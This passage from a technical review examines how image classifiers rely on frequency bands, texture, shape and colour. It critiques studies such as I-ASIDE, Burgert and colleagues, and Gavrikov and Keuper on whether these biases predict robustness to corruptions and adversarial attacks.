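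I-ASIDE's theoretical bound on the sampling error is too loose to be useful. For eight bands and 200 images, it is about nine times the standard deviation of the amount a band adds on a single image. The bound is this loose because it adds up the errors of all the combinations of bands, whereas a Shapley value averages them. Accounting for the averaging gives a standard error of at most 0.07 standard deviations, so 200 images may well be enough for a rough comparison. SAGE reports a confidence interval for every feature, and I-ASIDE could do the same for every band.

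### Are low bands robust features?

I-ASIDE measures how much a model uses each frequency band of clean photographs, but not whether the band still helps after a perturbation. Concluding that a model uses robust features because it uses low frequencies therefore depends entirely on the premise that low-frequency features are robust.

The premise has some support. *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN* (2020) also concluded that low-frequency features are more robust and that standard models rely more on high-frequency ones. De Mijolla and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks depended less on high frequencies than standard ones did, on both CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet.

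However, it does not hold in general. Fog changes mainly low frequencies, and the lowest frequencies were the fragile ones in Şirin and colleagues' texture tasks. Luo and colleagues themselves note that attacks on low frequencies can fool networks without people noticing. Shao and colleagues trained networks to prefer particular bands and suggested that a single band can contain both robust and fragile patterns.

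Averaging over a dataset hides further differences. Chen and colleagues found that the frequencies that helped a network recognise a goldfish were mostly low, while those that helped it recognise a shark were mostly high. They concluded that a frequency component's contribution does not depend only on its frequency.

Computing Shapley values for attacked images as well as clean ones makes it possible to test which frequency bands are robust instead of assuming it. For a standard ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the average contribution of high frequencies was close to zero on clean images and clearly negative on attacked ones. Repeating the calculation on foggy or low-contrast images would show which bands remain useful under those corruptions.

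## What estimates of feature reliance find across models

Luo and colleagues applied I-ASIDE to many models pretrained on ImageNet, from AlexNet to vision transformers. They computed each model's spectral robustness score using 200 images and eight frequency bands, then compared the scores with several measures of robustness.

### Does the frequency score track robustness?

The scores correlated with published mean corruption errors, with more robust models scoring higher. This fits the theory, but tuning the score's weights may have inflated the correlation. Mean corruption error also reflects clean accuracy, so if more accurate networks favour low frequencies, the two measures would correlate even if that preference did not improve robustness. Comparing models with similar clean accuracy would be a better test.

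For individual attacks and corruptions, Luo and colleagues used a different measure, the mean prediction error:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big|Q(y\mid x)-Q(y\mid x^*)\big|.$$

The score correlated with the average change in the probability of the correct label $y$ when a perturbation turns the image $x$ into $x^*$. The correlation held under the one-step attack and projected gradient descent, both with budgets from 0.1 to 0.2. It also held under white noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to 0.2 and Gaussian blur with kernels from 3 by 3 to 7 by 7 pixels.

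The results for attacks may reflect the models' confidence on clean images more than their robustness. If an attack lowers the probability of the correct label from 0.9 to zero in one model and from 0.5 to zero in another, the second looks more robust because its probability fell less, although both have failed completely. Such complete failures are likely because the attack budgets are large. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.1 is more than six times the usual 4/255 for ImageNet, and models without adversarial training are very unlikely to withstand projected gradient descent at that strength.

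The results for noise and blur are easier to interpret, but fog and reduced contrast would have been a more demanding test.

### Transformers, model size and label noise

Luo and colleagues compared architectures by plotting each model's eight band importances with t-SNE, which places models with similar values close together. Three vision transformers (ViT-B/16, Swin-B and MaxViT-T) clustered apart from most convolutional networks and were also more robust. Luo and colleagues concluded that transformers tend to use more robust features.

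Three models is a small sample, and the convolutional network EfficientNet was about as robust as the transformers. Luo and colleagues suggest that this is because EfficientNet's designers used an automated search that rewarded accuracy at any image resolution, which may have favoured low frequencies. Luo and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The paper is inconsistent about whether model size matters. Luo and colleagues write in the main text that the number of parameters does not correlate with robustness, but in the caption to the same results they answer yes when asking whether size plays a role. Luo's thesis reprints both statements.

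Luo and colleagues also examined label noise. They trained GoogLeNet, ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2 on Caltech101, a collection of photographs of 101 kinds of object, after replacing between 20% and 100% of the training labels with random ones. The more labels they replaced, the more evenly importance spread across the frequency bands. They concluded that label noise makes models use more non-robust features.

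However, a flat distribution may only mean that a network has learned less. With 100% random labels, the training set contains no information about the real classes, and Luo and colleagues found equally flat distributions in untrained networks. Suppose low and high frequencies have Shapley values of 3 and 1 in a network trained on correct labels, but 0.3 and 0.2 in one trained on noisy labels. The high frequencies' share rises from 25% to 40%, although their contribution falls by 80%. The raw Shapley values would show whether this happened. Label noise can also make a network fragile when the data contain no fragile pattern, as Nakkiran found with his black and white squares.

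### One architecture, two kinds of training

Networks with different architectures usually also differ in size, training recipe and clean accuracy, any of which could affect both the frequencies a network uses and its robustness. De Mijolla and colleagues removed most of these differences by comparing pairs of ResNet-50 networks. One network in each pair had standard training, and the other had adversarial training with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or 4/255 on Restricted ImageNet.

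On both datasets, the adversarially trained network relied on lower frequencies than the standard one. In one CIFAR-10 example, an attack made the standard network label a horse as a ship, and the Shapley values attributed this mistake to high frequencies. The robust network had relied only on low frequencies to recognise the same horse, and a separate attack on it failed. To check the method, de Mijolla and colleagues applied it to a network trained to recognise 47 kinds of texture. For woven and banded surfaces, the values peaked clearly at high frequencies that matched the regular patterns, so the method can detect reliance on fine detail where we would expect it.

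The comparison is still imperfect, because adversarial training also makes networks less confident. The Shapley values of all frequencies add up to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f_y(x)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[f_y(x')\big],$$

the average probability of the correct label minus the average when pictures and labels are paired at random. With ten equally common classes, a network that gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 has a total of 0.8 to divide, and one that gives it 0.6 has only 0.5. If high frequencies account for a fifth of each total, their values are 0.16 and 0.10, and the second network seems to use them less. It is therefore fairer to compare shares.

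Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues did normalise the values for each picture, in *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024), and reached the same conclusion by a different method. They describe images with wavelets, small wave patterns that each have a position as well as a scale. A Fourier frequency covers the whole picture, but a wavelet can represent fine detail in one place, such as an elephant's ear. If $z_k$ is the strength of wavelet $k$ in the picture and $f$ is the model's score for a class, the importance of that wavelet, measured from a baseline of zero, is

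$$z_k\int_0^1\frac{\partial f(\alpha z)}{\partial z_k}\,d\alpha.$$

The integral averages the gradient as the picture fades in from blank ($\alpha=0$) to complete ($\alpha=1$). If the score is a weighted sum, the result is $w_kz_k$, the amount that wavelet $k$ contributes. It therefore measures use better than the Fourier heat map, which measures only sensitivity. However, it requires access to the model's gradients, so it is not model-agnostic.

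Kasmi and colleagues added up the importance of all wavelets at each scale and averaged the results over 1,000 ImageNet pictures. A standard ResNet relied more on fine scales than did three ResNets trained with different versions of adversarial training. The researchers normalised the values, so a model's lower confidence alone should not produce this difference.

These results are relative, so they do not mean that standard ImageNet models rely mostly on fine detail, and they are compatible with Maiya and colleagues' finding that low and middle frequencies matter most to these models. They also come from very few networks. De Mijolla and colleagues report narrow error bands, but these reflect only the random sampling used to estimate the Shapley values, not how much the results would vary across training runs.

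### Removing shape, texture or colour

Frequency bands don't correspond neatly to what people notice in a picture. A sharp outline, for example, contains both low and high frequencies. Another approach is to remove a visible cue, such as texture, and measure how much accuracy falls.

This approach grew out of a dispute about how much image models rely on texture. Robert Geirhos and colleagues had made images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, for example a boat's outline with the texture of chairs. Convolutional networks usually classified these images by texture, while people classified them by shape. Many researchers concluded that these networks rely mainly on texture.

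In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object that the textures in these pictures also contained colours and pieces of outline, and filled the background as well as the object. People answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to think about shape. A conflict between cues also shows only which cue a model prefers, not how well it would do without the other.

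They instead altered ordinary photographs in four ways:

- **Global shape:** cut the picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffle the pieces.
- **Local shape:** do the same with a 6-by-6 grid, which also breaks up smaller parts of the object.
- **Texture:** apply a bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail but mostly keeps strong edges.
- **Colour:** convert the picture to shades of grey.

The experiment used 50 photographs from each of 16 broad categories. Twenty people saw each picture for a fifth of a second, then saw a noise pattern and chose from a list of category names. Each person saw only one version of any picture, so nobody could recognise an altered photograph from an earlier trial. The models classified the same pictures.

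The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a percentage of accuracy on the originals, for people and some of the 12 networks.

| | Global shape removed | Local shape removed | Texture removed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
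| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| ViT | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

ResNet-50 with basic training lost about a fifth of its accuracy when texture was removed from images, but nearly three quarters when local shape was removed. Burgert and colleagues concluded that ImageNet networks rely mainly on local shape. People also had the most trouble with images that lacked local shape, but they did much better than the networks. CLIP, which was trained on captioned images, came closest to the human results.

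Modern training more than doubled ResNet-50's relative accuracy without local shape, with no change in architecture. The modern ResNet-50 had a similar profile to ViT, a transformer, so part of the difference that Luo and colleagues found between transformers and convolutional networks may come from training. Model size doesn't explain the results, since EfficientNet (30.0 million parameters) and ConvNeXtV2 (28.6 million) had relative accuracies without local shape of 24.0% and 64.7%.

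The main weakness of the comparison is that the alterations differ in strength. Burgert and colleagues measured how much each one reduced fine detail, as a measure of texture, and edge structure, as a measure of shape. With nearly the same settings as in the main experiment, the bilateral filter reduced the texture measure by about 48% and the shape measure by 20%. Shuffling a 6-by-6 grid reduced the shape measure by about 82% and did not reduce the texture measure. The alterations therefore damaged local shape far more than texture.

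For the basic ResNet-50, removing local shape reduced accuracy about 3.5 times as much as removing texture did. Dividing each loss by the share of the cue removed lowers the ratio to about 2. This correction is rough because accuracy may not fall in proportion to the amount removed, but it suggests that local shape still matters more. The networks also lost much more accuracy than people did when texture was removed. The networks can therefore rely more on texture than people do without relying more on texture than on shape.

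The choice of photographs may also affect the result. Burgert and colleagues mostly used pictures that a ResNet-50 had classified with the highest confidence. These may contain so many clear cues that a network can lose one and still recognise the object. Shuffling also creates artificial borders between patches. Modern training often alters pictures, for example by blanking out parts of them, which may prepare a network for this kind of damage.

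The cues that networks rely on most depend on the task. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on five medical and five satellite or aerial datasets. To compare tasks with different numbers of classes, they rescaled each result so that guessing scored 0 and accuracy on unaltered images scored 1. The medical networks relied most on colour, although this varied between datasets, and the satellite and aerial networks relied more on texture than those in the other fields. Findings about ImageNet networks may therefore not apply to a network trained on tissue samples.

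### Small sets of frequencies that are enough

Removing a cue shows whether a model needs it. A different question is whether a few frequencies are enough for a model to recognise a class without anything else. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio call such a set a frequency shortcut in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (2025). To find shortcuts, they:

1. Divide the frequency grid into large patches and make many random selections, each containing 60% of the patches.
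2. Filter pictures of one class with each selection, and keep the selections that give the model the lowest loss.
3. Divide these selections into smaller patches and repeat.

Each round keeps 60% of the frequencies, so about 5% remain after six rounds on ImageNet ($0.6^6 \approx 0.047$). A class counts as having a shortcut if the model, given only those frequencies, still labels more than a chosen share of the class's images correctly.

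The search evaluates frequencies in combination, whereas an earlier method removed one frequency at a time and ranked each by the resulting loss. On ten ImageNet classes, the earlier method found strong shortcuts for only two, zebras and Siamese cats, while the new search found them for six. With the frequencies selected by the new search, a ResNet-18 recognised 88% of airliners and 90% of oxen, compared with 8% and 2% with those selected by the earlier method.

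On the full ImageNet, both convolutional networks and transformers used shortcuts, most of which corresponded to textures. In the most extreme case, a ResNet-18 recognised 66% of complete pictures in the "window screen" class but 94% of those reduced to the selected frequencies. Other objects in the complete pictures may interfere with recognition. But the filter might also make almost any picture look like a mesh, which the test would not detect because it counts only pictures of window screens. Applying the same filter to other classes would show how often the model wrongly labels them "window screen".

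Classes with shortcuts did better than other classes on ImageNet-C and under a one-step attack with a budget of 4/255, but worse on the artistic versions in ImageNet-R. Wang and colleagues argue that corruptions and small attacks leave most texture intact, while drawings and sculptures replace it.

The models also did better on these classes in ordinary photographs, so the classes may simply be easier, which could explain the better results on corrupted and attacked pictures. But models should also do better on artistic versions of easier classes, so their worse results on these classes in ImageNet-R are good evidence that they depend on texture to recognize them.

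This makes it harder to equate texture with non-robust features. If a texture still identifies its class after the worst small perturbation, it is a robust feature, even though it disappears in a drawing. But a one-step attack is too weak to show that a texture survives the worst perturbation, so repeating the test with projected gradient descent would be more convincing.

### Which biases predict robustness?

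Gavrikov and Keuper tested whether preferences for shapes or frequencies predict how well models handle unfamiliar pictures. In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, they compared 48 ResNet-50 networks trained only on ImageNet or altered versions of it. The training methods varied and included several forms of data augmentation, adversarial training and learning without labels.

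They measured shape bias with Geirhos and colleagues' conflicting pictures. For low-frequency bias, they removed high frequencies at four cut-offs, divided accuracy on the filtered pictures by clean accuracy, and averaged the results. They measured high-frequency bias the same way, but removed low frequencies instead. They also estimated each model's critical band, the range of frequencies in which added noise disrupts recognition.

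They then compared these biases with accuracy on four kinds of images: ordinary photographs, corrupted or unusually difficult photographs, drawings and other artwork, and adversarial images made with projected gradient descent.

Across all 48 networks, low-frequency bias correlated with accuracy under attack but not with accuracy on any of the other three kinds of test. High-frequency bias correlated negatively with accuracy under attack and positively with accuracy on the other three. That benefit levelled off as high-frequency bias increased. Even the network with the strongest high-frequency bias recognised only 9% of pictures from high frequencies alone. Using some fine detail seems to help with most pictures, but only networks with almost no high-frequency bias reached the highest accuracy under attack.

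Shape bias was no better as a general guide, because networks with more of it were less accurate on ordinary photographs. The width of the critical band correlated with several kinds of accuracy, but with the opposite sign for adversarial images. The band's centre did not correlate with any of these kinds of accuracy.

Gavrikov and Keuper's results also depended on which networks they included. Among networks without adversarial training, a stronger low-frequency bias correlated moderately with higher accuracy on corrupted pictures, drawings and attacked pictures. Among adversarially trained networks, it correlated with lower accuracy on both ordinary and corrupted photographs. Neither pattern was visible when the two groups were combined.

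This partly explains an apparent conflict with Luo and colleagues, who found that models with a preference for low frequencies made fewer errors on corrupted pictures. Their models were mostly ordinary pretrained networks, so the fairest comparison is with the networks without adversarial training, and for those the two studies agree. Once adversarially trained networks are included, the preference no longer predicts corruption robustness, so it is not reliable evidence that a model will cope with corruptions.

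Clean accuracy predicted accuracy on the other tests better than most of the biases did. Its correlation with average accuracy on those tests was 0.79, excluding adversarial images and one set of stylised photographs. This makes it more important to adjust I-ASIDE's correlations for clean accuracy.

Fixing the architecture removes one confounder, but the correlations still do not establish causation, because a training method may change both the frequencies that a network uses and its robustness without one affecting the other. The adversarially trained networks were also very similar, since they differed only in the type and size of attack. Six measures of bias, four kinds of test and three groupings of networks gave 72 correlations, of which about four would reach the 5% significance level by chance even if none were real.

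### Comparing the designs

The most consistent finding is that adversarial training reduces reliance on fine detail. De Mijolla and colleagues found this using Shapley values, and Kasmi and colleagues found it using wavelets. Gavrikov and Keuper showed that adversarially trained networks could barely recognise pictures from high frequencies alone. These methods have different flaws, so a single artefact is unlikely to explain all three results.

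Studies disagree about texture largely because they measure different things, and their results could all be correct for the same network. Suppose a network can recognise a zebra from either its stripes or its outline. The method of Wang and colleagues would find a shortcut, because the stripes are enough on their own. The method of Burgert and colleagues would find little reliance on texture, because removing the stripes would reduce accuracy only slightly. If an image combined a zebra's stripes with a horse's outline, the network might still answer "zebra", which would count as a texture bias in the experiment of Geirhos and colleagues.

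Shapley values combine the first two questions, because they count what a cue adds both alone and on top of the others. Calculating them for shape, texture and colour requires testing all eight combinations of cues present or absent. Burgert and colleagues have tested seven, using the original pictures, removing one cue at a time and, in further tests on ordinary photographs, removing two at a time. With two cues removed, accuracy was highest when only shape remained and lowest when only colour remained. The missing test would remove all three cues, although the different strengths of the alterations would still affect the result.

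Even a correct Shapley value describes only the model it was computed for. *Illusion of Explainability* (2026) reports that networks identifying crops from satellite images did no better when retrained on the five wavelength bands with the highest Shapley values than when retrained on the five with the lowest. The bands overlapped so much that three combined measurements captured 98.4% of the variation in all ten. A low-ranked band may therefore contain useful information that the original model got from another band. The same problem could arise with spatial frequency bands.

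Researchers have to change a model's reliance on a frequency and then measure robustness to find out whether the reliance causes robustness. Shao and colleagues did this and found that a near-perfect correlation was not causal. The correlations reported by Luo and colleagues could also be non-causal.

An easier first step would be to compute I-ASIDE's scores for Gavrikov and Keuper's 48 publicly available networks. These networks share one architecture, and the score's weights were fixed without them. If the scores still predicted accuracy on corrupted images after adjustment for clean accuracy, neither differences in architecture nor tuning of the score's weights could explain the result.
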